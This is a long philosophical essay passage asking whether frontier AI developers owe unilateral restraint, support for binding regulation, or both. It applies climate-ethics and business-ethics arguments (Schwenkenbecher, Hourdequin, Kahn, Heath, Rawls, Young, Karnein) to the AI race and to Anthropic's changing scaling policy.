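Johnson thought the lone herder had no duty to cut back because her sacrifice would achieve nothing. Some of his critics reply that it can be wrong to contribute to a harm even when stopping would not prevent it. Others argue that people who campaign against a practice should not engage in it, or that restraint achieves more than Johnson thought because other people notice it.

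### Contributing to a harm

Killing someone is wrong even if another person would have killed the victim anyway. Carbon emissions, by contrast, do harm only when very many people cause them, as Schwenkenbecher (2012) explains in *Is there an obligation to reduce one's individual carbon footprint?* Her example is Paula, who could cycle to work but often drives. Each round trip emits about 0.01 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or two tonnes over 200 trips, but the planet will warm whether or not she drives.

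Philosophers call a harm *overdetermined* when more people contribute to it than it takes to bring it about. Suppose five attackers stab a man to death, and three of the wounds would have been enough. Each attacker can truthfully say that the man would have died even if he had not taken part. If that were a good defence, all five could use it, and nobody would have done anything wrong. Schwenkenbecher relies here on Derek Parfit's principle that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, Paula's emissions matter because other people also emit, so she can't use their emissions as an excuse.

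People who contribute to a collective harm are not always to blame for it. Schwenkenbecher takes three conditions for blame from Cripps. The contributors must have known, or been in a position to know, that their acts would together cause harm. They must have been able to foresee that enough other people would act the same way. And they must have been able, between them, to avoid the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. AI developers meet the first two conditions more clearly than most motorists do, since the heads of several companies have said publicly that the pace of the race is dangerous. Whether they meet the third is more doubtful if some foreign developers would never stop. Cripps concludes that the group has a duty to act and that its members' duties derive from the group's. Schwenkenbecher goes further, holding that each member must stop contributing.

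The case for holding back may not depend on Parfit's principle. In the two-firm example, a firm that goes Fast against a Fast rival adds two percentage points to the risk of disaster. The firm causes that increase, and the people who bear it never agreed to it. If it is wrong to impose a serious risk on strangers for commercial gain, it is still wrong when a rival is already imposing a larger one. Parfit's principle matters only if the rival would add as much risk as the firm avoided by holding back.

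Schwenkenbecher is more cautious about a duty based on the good that restraint might do. She suggests that people outside an organised group must contribute to a shared benefit only if they know that enough others are likely to contribute too, and only if no comparable option would achieve more. She doubts that individual emission cuts meet either condition. A developer would therefore no longer have this kind of duty when rivals refuse to slow down, but would still have a duty not to add to a harm.

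### "If we stop, a less careful firm leads"

Developers usually reply that if they held back, someone worse would take the lead (the *replaceability defence*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces several complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that it responded to the White House accord by saying "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but he still defends the strategy of staying at the frontier.

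The defence combines two claims, that someone else would do the work and that they would do it more dangerously. Suppose a firm's haste adds two percentage points of risk. If the firm holds back, a rival does a fraction *s* of the work and does it *m* times as dangerously. Holding back then lowers the risk by 2(1 − *sm*) points. If the rival takes over half the work and is equally careful, the risk falls by one point. If it takes over all the work and is one and a half times as dangerous, the risk rises by one point. Even a rival that is twice as dangerous must take over more than half the work before holding back raises the risk.

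So the defence can succeed, at least for someone who judges acts by their results. It is strongest when a rival would quickly replace nearly all of what the developer holds back with something clearly worse. But if the rival needs a year to catch up, holding back gains a year for safety research, even if the rival eventually builds the same model.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason to resist the defence even when it would lead to better outcomes. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that simply comparing outcomes leaves out the special responsibility each person has for what he does. This is persuasive when George's refusal would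 make only a small difference. It is harder to accept if taking the job would prevent a massacre, and some developers believe they are in roughly that position.

The defence does not cover everything a developer does. Like Johnson's argument, it does not excuse releasing a model that is dangerous by itself. It does not justify pulling further ahead of a less careful rival when staying level would be enough to keep the rival from leading. Nor does it justify skipping a precaution that would hardly affect the developer's competitive position.

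Developers who use this defence are also judging their own carefulness. Two rivals may each believe that they are the more careful one, and at most one is right. Each stands to earn a great deal of money by believing it. A developer that relies on the defence should at least be able to say which rival it has in mind, what that rival would do with the lead, and what evidence would change its view.

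Amodei's argument in his reply to Calvin rests on more than replacement. He also claims that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". If he is right, and rivals do copy the safer practice, the lead has a value that the calculation above leaves out.

### Practising what one campaigns for

Marion Hourdequin argued in 2010 that a person who is committed to a political solution to climate change should also cut her own emissions, because integrity requires her political and personal conduct to fit together. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, restates the argument in steps:

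1. People have a *prima facie* obligation, which stronger reasons can override, to work towards a collective political solution.
2. People ought to live with integrity.
3. If so, they also have a prima facie obligation to reduce their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of them.
4. Therefore they have that obligation, with the same exception.

Hedberg takes integrity to mean at least that a person's conduct matches her convictions, that she sticks to those convictions, and that she is willing to act on them. An animal rights activist who constantly eats factory-farmed meat lacks integrity. Hedberg borrows a case from Thomas Hill to show that we value integrity even when it is ineffective. We admire an old woman in Nazi Germany who protests against a new law persecuting Jews, even though her neighbours think her a silly eccentric and her protest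 will change nothing.

Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong both accept the first step. A developer that accepts a duty to support binding rules would therefore need a reason to reject the duty of restraint. Keeping quiet about the dangers of AI would not remove that need, because the first step concerns what people ought to work for, whatever they have said in public. But someone who thinks that firms owe *only* restraint cannot use this argument, since it starts from the political duty.

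A developer might claim the exception in the third step. Hedberg accepts that Al Gore may fly around the country to warn people about climate change, because his flights could prevent far more emissions than they cause. Hedberg also excuses an activist who puts all her energy into the campaign and neglects her own emissions because cutting them would get in the way. A company that says it must build frontier models to be heard in Washington makes a similar claim. But Gore flew to campaign, whereas a frontier developer would presumably train large models even if no legislator wanted its advice, so it can't excuse all of its racing as necessary for campaigning.

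Integrity is a poor guide to how much a company must give up. Hourdequin asks the climate activist to make some effort and generally avoid frivolous emissions. By that standard, a company could delay one minor product and say its conduct now matched its convictions.

### What restraint tells other people

In a second paper, *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), Hourdequin replied to Johnson that unilateral reductions can communicate something to others and change the structure of a collective action problem, making it easier to solve. She argued that these problems are much easier when people are inclined to cooperate and trust others to reciprocate than when they behave as traditional game theory assumes. Societies therefore need moral norms of restraint, and we should follow them ourselves.

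This could work in the version of the two-firm example where both firms earn 9 by being Careful, because a firm in that version races only if it doubts its rival. Suppose the rival accepts a costly delay, and this raises the firm's estimate of the chance that the rival will be Careful from 60% to 70%. That passes the two-thirds threshold, so the firm does better by being Careful too. In the original version, reassurance is not enough, because a firm earns more by going Fast even against a Careful rival. One firm's restraint would have to change what the other firm wants, perhaps by making haste embarrassing or by leading customers to expect more caution.

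Schwenkenbecher makes a similar case for influence. She thinks skipping one car journey will affect nobody, but making a habit of it can set an example and prompt organised action. She cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that well-informed people who can build trust often make sacrifices without waiting for an authority to impose rules. AI companies are few enough to build such trust, though their secrecy makes it harder.

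Johnson (2011) moved some way towards Hourdequin's view in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, his reply to her first paper. He agreed that people are obliged to reduce their own emissions, but denied that they must cut them to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. In his view, their primary obligation is to organise and accept a collective scheme, and they owe only limited reductions in support of it. Hourdequin's second paper, printed directly after his, noted that they agreed on some obligation but differed over how effectively personal reductions spur broader change. That question is largely factual, and the answer could be quite different for six AI companies than for millions of motorists.

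Johnson's limit leaves a developer with a modest duty to hold back as far as this helps bring about a rule, for example by showing that a slower schedule is workable. The developer need not match the pace that a good law would set. Someone who accepts the argument from harm will find this too lenient, because the public bears the added risk whether or not the restraint persuades anybody.

Liam Murphy proposed a different limit, which Schwenkenbecher discusses. He holds that when people must act together to do good, those who do their part need not sacrifice more than they would if everyone did. In the original two-firm example, a firm loses money by being Careful alone but would gain if both firms were Careful, so Murphy's principle seems to release it from being Careful alone. But the principle concerns beneficence, the duty to do good for others, and a firm that is endangering people cannot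 treat safety as charity and excuse itself because its rivals haven't done their part.

Schwenkenbecher answers complaints about the burden of cutting emissions by arguing that large gains can justify large sacrifices and that many cuts are a small burden. Some AI precautions are also a small burden, but months of delay at the frontier are not. She also allows people with strong "collective ability", Iris Young's term for the relative ease with which some can organise action against an injustice, to prioritise collective action over cutting their own emissions. Few groups have more of this ability than the heads of frontier AI companies. Her case for personal restraint is aimed mainly at people who would otherwise do nothing, so it supports a duty of restraint less firmly for AI developers than for Paula.

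### Acting as if the missing law were in force

A Kantian might argue that a firm should not race, because it could not want every firm to race. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), shows why this test must be applied carefully in a market. He thinks the Golden Rule solves most collective action problems, such as litter on the subway. But we don't want a petrol station owner to ask, before cutting prices, how she would like it if the station across the street did the same to her. Customers gain from a price war, which is why the law forces firms to compete.

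Heath concludes that competition suspends some ordinary moral rules, but only for conduct that serves competition's purpose. He gives the example of a race, where an athlete who trains harder forces the others to do the same and gives spectators a better race, while one who takes steroids forces the others to ruin their health by taking them too. In Hungary in 1994, producers competed by mixing ground-up paint, much of it containing lead, into paprika to improve its colour. This poisoned customers and put producers who sold pure paprika at a disadvantage. The practice was so widespread that officials had to destroy all the paprika in the country's shops.

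This is the basis of the *market failures approach* to business ethics. A market failure is a condition that prevents competition from producing efficient results, such as a cost that a firm imposes on outsiders without paying for it. Heath argues that firms must not profit from such failures, even where the law allows it, because the law is too blunt to prohibit every harmful strategy. The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein roughly describes this as a duty to behave as if ideal regulations were in force. Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, report that Heath, in his 2023 book, asks firms to avoid imposing costs on outsiders, or at least to minimise them.

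Suppose no law requires a developer to test whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The test would cost $30 million, including revenue lost from the delay. It would reduce the chance of an outbreak costing $1 trillion by one in 10,000, so its expected benefit is $100 million, nearly all of it to people outside the company. An ideal regulator would require the test, so the developer must carry it out, even though a rival that skips it will reach customers first. The rival saves money by leaving other people to bear part of the cost, not by finding a cheaper way to make a safe model. If the test reduced the chance by only one in a million, its expected benefit would be $1 million, and the developer could justifiably skip it.

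The approach therefore leads directly to a duty of restraint and gives some indication of its size. But nobody knows these probabilities. Heath thinks managers are usually best placed to tell whether a strategy lowers costs or merely shifts them to others. Mejia and Mass object that few managers have the training in economics and philosophy to recognise a morally objectionable market failure, or would know what to do about one. AI developers do employ people who study catastrophic risk, but those people disagree by large factors about how likely it is.

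A duty to seek the missing law is harder to derive. One of Heath's rules for firms is not to oppose rule changes meant to correct a market failure. He criticises American carmakers for lobbying against seat belts and catalytic converters, and calls such conduct doubly unethical because the firms exploited a failure and then spent money to preserve it. He does not, however, ask firms to propose or support new rules, and Mejia and Mass note that relations between firms and the state are outside the scope of the 2023 book.

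Heath's theory concerns which ways of making money are acceptable, and he says that managers need not aim at the greater good so long as their methods are consistent with it. A developer that behaves as if the testing law existed already does what the law would require, so on this theory it has no further duty to make its rivals do the same. It is odd for the theory to stop there, since Heath also thinks that rules, not competitors' good intentions, keep competition healthy. Someone could extend his view to include a duty to campaign for rules, but would need an additional premise about who is responsible for them.

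Heath argues that a firm should "take the high road" when restraint puts it at a competitive disadvantage, as a good athlete would rather lose than cheat against a cheating opponent. He recognises that losing can have severe consequences in business, but he holds that rivals' misconduct is at best an excuse and never a justification. Unlike a justified act, an excused act is still wrong, though the person who did it deserves less blame. On this view, a developer that skips the test to avoid bankruptcy has still wronged the public, though we might not blame it much. One that skips the test to move from second place to first has a much weaker excuse.

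Heath presents his demands as an ideal and admits that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from meeting all of them in the near term. Rauterberg, reviewing Heath's earlier book on the subject in *The Corporation's Place in Society* (2016), calls the requirements "plainly utopian" and argues that today's corporate marketplace effectively punishes any ethical conduct that cuts into profits. If so, firms may have a duty of restraint that they mostly fail to fulfill. That gives people who want safer AI a practical reason to prefer binding rules, even if Heath is right about what each firm owes without them.

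### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once adopted something close to a unilateral duty of restraint. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out safety and security measures for successive levels of AI capability. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more powerful models before it could apply the measures they required. Except in an extreme emergency, this promise did not depend on what rivals did.

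A revision in October 2024 gave the replaceability defence more scope. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. In effect, the company would replace a duty of restraint with a duty to support rules.

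Version 3 followed in 2026. Calvin writes, in a list Mowshowitz reproduces, that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects that Anthropic added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. In his reply, he contrasted them with costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including strict filters against biological misuse.

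Flexibility is a reasonable argument for changing a policy that would force a pause over a trivial risk or a badly designed test, but a weaker one for removing the obligation to pause when the risk is serious. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hardest, and a company that can reconsider then has only an option to stop. By Hedberg's standard of integrity, which includes sticking to one's convictions under pressure, the change looks bad unless Anthropic had come to believe that the original promise was mistaken, as it may well have. If a pause would put a more reckless company in the lead, keeping the promise could increase the danger, and nobody should want a firm to do that just to be consistent.

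Hourdequin's argument also shows a drawback of the change. A rival that believed Anthropic would stop at a certain point had some reason to think it could safely stop there too, and that reason is now weaker. Anthropic has not given up restraint, since it delayed a training run in November 2026, but a rival cannot predict a discretionary delay the way it could predict a promised one.

Campaigners have asked developers for more than any version of the policy offered. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute wanted the pause to include every key developer and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects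 superhuman AI to kill everyone, thought this far too weak. He wrote "Shut it all down" in Time that month, but he too was asking for a worldwide ban enforced by governments.

Two people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in September 2025. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's office in London, asked the company to commit to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to stop too. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanded that the company stop whether or not anyone else did.

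## The case that developers owe both, and when

Johnson's argument for organising is compatible with his critics' arguments for holding back, so a developer could owe both duties. *Mitigation Duties* (Bourban, 2023), a survey of who must do what about climate change, concludes that the two duties complement each other for individuals. But a duty to support rules can't bind every company in every situation, because a firm has little to offer if no legislator will listen to it or if it has nothing workable to propose. Philosophers and business scholars have given several grounds for the duty, and each suggests a condition for when it applies.

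### Seeking a rule as a precaution

Kahn argues in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* (2014) that working for a collective agreement can be a precaution against harm, like those people must take when they put on a firework display. In her example, herders rely on a shared pasture to feed and clothe their families. A herder can be certain of not contributing to its ruin only if she removes all her animals, which would leave her as badly off as the ruin itself. Kahn thinks we cannot reasonably ask that of her, but we can ask her to help set up an enforceable agreement under which everyone can go on grazing their animals safely.

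Johnson reached the same conclusion from everyone's duty to promote the common good. Kahn does not dispute his argument, but she adds a negative duty to avoid contributing to harm. People who deny that we must help strangers can still accept the duty. It also requires more effort from herders than from bystanders, so an AI developer would have to do more to end the race than a bank with equally good political connections.

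Kahn argues that a herder who halves her flock still contributes to the danger, so she must still seek an agreement. A developer that releases its models six months late is in the same position. Kahn gives two reasons why an agreement is a better precaution than separate cuts. First, a critical mass of herders can set up and enforce an agreement, while separate cuts work only if almost everyone makes them. Second, no herder can work out her fair share alone, because some have larger families to feed and others could live off fewer animals. Developers would disagree in the same way about whether a limit on training should be equal for all, reward a good safety record, or let companies that are behind catch up.

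Kahn excuses the herder from leaving the pasture because the herder's children would go hungry. No one goes hungry if a company trains fewer frontier models, and it could keep selling the ones it has. Kahn's reason for not demanding withdrawal therefore applies only weakly to developers, even though her reason for seeking a rule applies in full.

Kahn asks only for reasonable precautions, which means weighing how serious and likely the harm is against the burden of the effort and its chance of success. If the other herders are apathetic, it may be unreasonable to demand that one herder organise them. She mentions two replies. Christopher Woodard argues that a person can have reason to play her part in a good pattern of action even if others probably won't play theirs. Shelly Kagan argues that a small chance of making a large difference can count as much as the certainty of making a small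 one.

The two-firm example shows how Kagan's point applies to a campaign. The rule lowers the risk of disaster from 10% to 2%, so a campaign that makes the rule one percentage point more likely to pass lowers the expected risk by 0.08 points. That is a large benefit if the disaster would kill millions of people, but it is much less than the two-point reduction the firm could achieve by holding back alone. To do as much good, the campaign would have to make the rule 25 points more likely to pass. Kahn notes that when there are few users, one user's support can make a significant difference to whether an agreement succeeds, and this is true of frontier AI.

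### Who must hold back in the meantime

In her later paper, Kahn asks who must hold back when a rule would come too late. In her example, twenty agents release chemical A into a lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three together, in any amount, produce a gas that kills six people.

Kahn reads Derek Parfit's principle as requiring only the twenty who release A to stop, because they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. But the six die if even one of the twenty refuses. Kahn prefers a principle she takes from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, which requires everyone whose action could help cause the harm to hold back, provided that the harm is still "up in the air" and such restraint could help prevent it. This principle restricts all ninety agents, but the six survive if any one of the three groups complies in full. It also avoids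 placing the whole burden on twenty people merely because their group is the smallest.

An AI disaster might likewise need several ingredients, such as a very capable model, a large supply of chips and a customer who misuses the model. The frontier developers are probably the smallest group involved, so Parfit's principle would put the whole burden on them. Nefsky's would extend it to chipmakers and perhaps investors, but both principles require developers to hold back.

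Kahn's duty of restraint applies only while the outcome is still open, which limits when a developer can cite its rivals' conduct as a reason not to hold back. The duty lapses if that conduct makes disaster certain whatever the developer does, or if there is no real danger. But a chief executive who says publicly that the race is dangerous and that the world can still avoid disaster has described the situation in which the duty applies. A rival's refusal to slow down makes restraint less useful but does not necessarily settle the outcome.

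Kahn's duty of restraint ends once an effective and fair rule is in force. The firm must then obey the rule and help check that the regulator does its job. Before the rule is in force, she allows exceptions for people with strong reasons to act, as long as the exceptions don't become so common that the harm returns. A developer might claim an exception for a model it needs for safety research, but it could hardly claim one for every commercial release.

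### Rawls's duty to help create just institutions

The political philosopher John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, section 19) that everyone has a *natural duty of justice*, whether or not they have agreed to it. The duty requires us to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us. It also requires us to help bring about just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when doing so would not burden us too much.

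Later in the book, Rawls explains why goodwill is seldom enough. People with a sense of justice will do their share if they believe enough others will do theirs, but usually only an enforced rule can assure them of that. This fits the version of the two-firm example in which both firms earn 9 by being Careful, because each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

Rawls's duty is owed only to *just* arrangements, so a developer would have no duty under it to support a law that slowed the race by handing the whole market to the current leader. The limit on cost is harder to apply, because a company might count only the money it spends campaigning for a law, or also what it expects to lose once the law takes effect. In the two-firm example, the law raises each firm's earnings from 4 to 6, so only the campaign is a cost. But a firm that expects to win the race might lose a great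 deal under the same law. Not every large loss can excuse a firm, though, because then the firms that profit most from the lack of a rule would have the least duty to seek one.

Rawls's duty may also not apply to companies, since he described it as a duty of individuals. One answer is that the people who run a company keep their natural duties when they go to work. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown compares Rawls with the political theorist Iris Marion Young and argues that we are all agents of justice, although we tend to leave that role to the state. This supports a duty on executives but leaves open how much of the company's money they should spend on it.

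### Young on power and privilege

Young developed her view from the clothing industry. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter used a contractor, which hired factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners in such chains say that competition forces them to pay low wages, and many do operate close to bankruptcy.

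Young thinks we should blame a manager who breaks the labour laws or has workers beaten. But blame doesn't cover most of the people who keep the system going by following its normal rules. She argues that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, and that they can meet this responsibility only by acting together. She cares more about improving what happens next than punishing what has already happened.

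Contributors do not all owe the same effort. In the full version of the essay, Young (2006) proposes four considerations for deciding who should do more:

- *Power* is the influence a person or organisation has over the process that causes the injustice.
- *Privilege* is how much they benefit from it. Those who benefit most can usually change their conduct with less hardship.
- *Interest* is their stake in changing the structure, so victims share the responsibility too.
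- *Collective ability* is the ease of organising that Schwenkenbecher also considers.

A frontier developer ranks high on power, privilege and collective ability. Its interest in a rule depends on whether it expects to win the race. In the two-firm example, both firms would gain from a rule, but a firm sure of winning may prefer the race. Young's approach also gives some responsibility to the investors who fund the race and the customers who reward the fastest company.

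Shared responsibility can become an excuse if everybody waits for everybody else. Young did not intend shared responsibility to replace blame, and AI developers are much easier to blame than shoppers because there are few of them and they know what they are building. They are more like the big retailers than the subcontractor on the edge of bankruptcy, since the retailers usually make large profits and set the terms for everyone below them.

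Young does not say how much influence an agent needs before it has to act. Bourban reports Simon Caney's related principle that people with the power to compel, induce or enable others to act well have a responsibility to do so. On both views, the duty grows with influence and has no sharp cutoff.

### Managers and the rules of the market

In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?* (2009), the business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh argues that multinational companies operating in countries without working courts or honest officials have a responsibility to promote well-ordered institutions there. He draws on Rawls's later work but, like Kahn, derives the responsibility from a negative duty not to cause harm. He also answers the objection that companies would be interfering in other people's politics. In *Multinational Corporations, Global Justice and Corporate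 Responsibility* (2013), Hsieh returned to whether companies must actively promote justice or only avoid adding to injustice.

Hsieh's argument applies only indirectly to an American AI developer, because the United States has a legislature and courts, though it may lack a particular law. If Congress has considered a rule and rejected it, the developer can't act as if no institution existed to decide the matter. It may try again to persuade legislators, but it isn't entitled to bypass them.

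*Do managers have a role to play in sustaining the institutions of capitalism?* (Henderson and Ramanna, 2015) starts from the economist Milton Friedman's claim that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Henderson and Ramanna think this claim depends on three moral commitments: profit-seeking raises general welfare, protects individual freedom, and keeps faith with the investors who trusted managers with their money. Profit-seeking does these things only if competition is free and fair, so managers who distort the rules of the market undermine their own justification for pursuing profit.

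Henderson and Ramanna argue that a company may lobby for its own interests in a "thick" political process, where informed opponents can answer it. The duty to lobby against its own interests arises in a "thin" process, where a special interest has a lot to gain and has expertise from experience that outsiders cannot easily acquire, and where hardly anyone represents the public.

Their main examples come from accounting. When one company buys another, it often pays more than the current value of the identifiable assets, and accountants record the difference as *goodwill*. Around 2000, American rule-makers considered requiring buyers to count goodwill as a cost over time. Several large investment banks, which earn fees from mergers, lobbied successfully to let managers decide when, if ever, to recognise the cost. Managers then generally avoided recognising it when doing so might reduce the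 chief executive's bonus. Ordinary investors lacked the expertise to object, and each had too little at stake to make objecting worthwhile.

Politicians, campaigners and journalists all take part in the public argument over whether to regulate AI. But a law also has to specify which models it covers, how to measure their abilities and what counts as failing a test, and few people outside the companies have the data to argue about these details. For example, the choice to measure progress by perplexity, as OpenAI proposed, could decide whether a limit has any effect, but it would never become an election issue. Henderson and Ramanna's argument therefore applies mainly to the details of a law, and much less to whether there should be one. A developer that knows a proposed test is easy to pass should tell the legislators, even if a harder test would delay its next product.

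Extending the argument to safety requires another premise, because Henderson and Ramanna wrote about the conditions for fair competition. The market failures approach supplies it by treating profit from passing risks on to outsiders as improper. Shareholders might object that managers have no right to spend shareholders' money this way. Henderson and Ramanna reply by citing US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito's remark that corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else".

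### A test with five parts

None of these writers offers a complete test for when an AI developer must support a binding rule, but their conditions fit together. A developer has a duty to back or initiate a rule if it meets all five parts:

1. *There is a real collective action problem.* The danger comes from the race, and the developer can't remove it alone. If its own model is the danger, it should fix or withhold the model without waiting for a law. This condition comes from Kahn.
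2. *The developer has actual influence.* Its money, expertise or reputation could make the rule more likely to pass or better designed. Young and Caney both tie responsibility to power.
3. *A feasible rule would be better than none.* A legislature could pass it, an authority could enforce it, and its benefits would exceed its harms. Rawls requires the arrangement to be just, and Kahn points out that a resource may be too unimportant to justify limiting people's liberty.
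4. *The cost is bearable.* Rawls and Kahn both set this limit.
5. *The means are legitimate.* The developer works through the public's institutions and does not exploit its expertise to mislead them. Hsieh's worry about interference and Henderson and Ramanna's account of thin processes both support this.

Influence and cost are matters of degree. Even a developer with little influence owes some effort, and it owes more as its influence grows. The other three parts can rule out a campaign altogether. For example, a developer should not campaign for a harmful law or bribe a senator to pass a good one, however much influence it has.

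The duty *not to obstruct* arises more easily. A firm needs almost no money and no special access to refrain from fighting a rule, so this duty depends mainly on whether the rule would be better than none. A firm may oppose a bad rule, but firms tend to judge rules in their own favour, so a firm that opposes every bill should be able to describe a rule it would accept.

Restraint has different conditions, which come from Kahn's later paper. Serious harm must be near, the outcome must still be open, holding back must be able to help, a rule must be unlikely to arrive in time, and the burden must be proportionate. A developer owes both duties when both the five-part test and these conditions are met. This could happen quite often, because there is no law yet while a company is still campaigning for one.

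### Applying the test to three developers

Suppose a leading developer with lobbyists earns $20 billion a year, and a serious campaign for a speed limit would cost it $20 million a year, a thousandth of its revenue. Its lobbyists already know the relevant legislators, so it cannot claim to lack influence. If the race is a collective action problem, the hard parts of the test are whether a feasible rule is better than none and whether the company uses legitimate means.

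Nobody can be sure in advance that a new law will work, so the company needs to show only that the rule is a better bet than no rule. It can make the law more likely to work by offering legislators its test results. If someone else has already drafted a workable bill, the company should usually back it, because a competing draft could divide the bill's supporters. If no bill exists, the company should help write one.

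Legitimate means would include telling legislators the same thing in private as in public and disclosing how much the company stands to gain. The company would also owe some restraint while the bill is pending. Its wealth makes a delay easier to bear, and spending money on lobbying is too small a sacrifice to excuse it from a larger one.

A company with thirty employees that adapts existing models for hospitals, for example, isn't trying to build the most capable system. It adds little to the race, so it owes less under Kahn's argument. Assigning one person full-time to AI policy would take up a thirtieth of its staff, and a single small company probably wouldn't change a vote.

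A small laboratory can still contribute in two ways. Opponents of regulation often speak on behalf of small companies, and the laboratory can refuse to lend its name to a campaign against a law that exempts it. It can also tell legislators what compliance would cost a company of its size. It could manage a letter or an afternoon of testimony, and legislators might believe a small company on this point when they would not believe a large one. The laboratory would have a stronger duty if it joined an association of several hundred similar companies, because together they could do more while its own burden stayed low.

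A small developer's duty of restraint depends on what it builds. If it trained a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it would owe restraint despite its size. If it were building a hospital product without that kind of risk, slowing down would do very little for safety and might deprive patients of something useful.

Bourban thinks that promoting collective action is rarely too demanding for individuals, but he makes an exception for citizens of authoritarian states that severely punish criticism of the government. The same exception should protect a developer's staff in a country where firms have little say over law, if a public campaign for binding rules could put them in prison.

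A developer may have more influence than it seems to when a government writes AI rules without consulting the public, because the government may still depend on developers for technical advice. Very few others then take part in the process. Henderson and Ramanna's argument implies that the developer should give honest advice in this situation, even when it leads to a stricter rule. We would normally object to a company that worked only in private, but this is easier to excuse where open debate is impossible.

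The developer also has to consider what the government would do with a new regulator. Officials could use powers over AI models to silence critics or to take the models for themselves. Kahn warns that coercive authorities have committed great crimes, and asks anyone who sets up a new one to attend to accountability and the balance of powers. In some countries, a developer could reasonably conclude that having no rule would be safer. On Hsieh's account, a foreign company might have a broader responsibility to support better institutions.

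A developer that can't campaign for binding rules has no campaign to cite as a reason for postponing restraint. Kahn's duty to hold back becomes more important if no fair rule is coming soon. But the government may order the developer to build faster. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the most we could then ask is that the developer go no faster than it must, or that its staff leave if they safely can.

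### When rivals refuse their share

Companies can also leave campaigning to others. Suppose six developers would all benefit from a law, and a campaign to pass it would cost $60 million, or $10 million each. If four refuse to pay, the other two could each contribute $10 million to a campaign that is now too small, or *take up the slack* by paying $30 million each.

Liam Murphy and the political philosopher David Miller both deny that people must do more when others fail to do their share. Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that such failures do not enlarge anyone else's share. He writes, as quoted in Collins's *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* (2017), that "your responsibility remains your responsibility, it does not become mine". On this view, each willing developer owes at most $10 million.

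Miller imagines that Bert steals Anne's money and runs away. He thinks it would be bizarre to tell Charles that he must compensate her. If some people do their part and others don't, those who didn't are responsible for the injustice that remains.

Anja Karnein replies, in *Putting Fairness in its Place* (2014), that this conflates two duties. The four companies that refuse to pay have wronged the two that are willing, so the willing companies have a complaint against them. But the people whom the race endangers have not wronged the willing companies, and they still need protection just as much. On Karnein's view, each willing company should pay the $30 million if the campaign still has a reasonable chance of success.

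Collins largely sides with Karnein. Taking up the slack doesn't excuse the refusers, who remain fully to blame. One person's wrongdoing often adds to another's duties, as when we have to help people whom someone else has oppressed or exploited. Collins accepts that there is a limit. She discusses the 1979 Air New Zealand crash, which killed 257 people and was traced by an inquiry to the airline's administrative procedures. She thinks present-day staff should not have to become destitute to compensate the victims' families, but that they could fairly go without a pay rise. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, an extra $20 million is far closer to a forgone pay rise than to destitution.

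Suppose the two developers pay for the campaign and it fails. On Murphy's and Miller's views, each can say that it has done its share of the campaigning and that its rivals are responsible for the lack of a law. But neither can excuse its own part in the race this way. Charles took none of Anne's money, whereas a developer that is still racing is like someone who took some of it. It should at least stop adding to the danger where it reasonably can.

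On Karnein's view, a developer that fails once to secure binding rules should try again, perhaps with a different bill or in a different country, until further attempts are hopeless or too burdensome. It might also have to do more than a fair scheme would have required, for example by paying for defences against the misuse of its rivals' models.

A developer can take up the slack more easily by spending money than by slowing down. In the two-firm example, six of the eight points by which a rule lowers the risk depend on the rival becoming Careful as well, and the first firm can't slow down on the rival's behalf. So Karnein's argument, applied to this example, favours more campaigning and more spending on defences, but does not require longer delays that achieve nothing further.

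Kahn's earlier paper suggests how much restraint developers still owe after a campaign fails. She considers the view that only herders who use more than a sustainable share contribute to the ruin of the pasture. If that view is right, and the herders can't reach an agreement, each must cut back to a sustainable level. For AI developers, that would mean moving no faster than safety research can keep up. Nobody knows exactly how fast that is, but some releases are clearly too fast.

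This also helps with the gap in Johnson's account of failed campaigns. A developer could decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as the end of a legislative session without a vote, and announce what restraint it would then adopt. If it leaves both decisions until later, it can always describe the campaign as unfinished.

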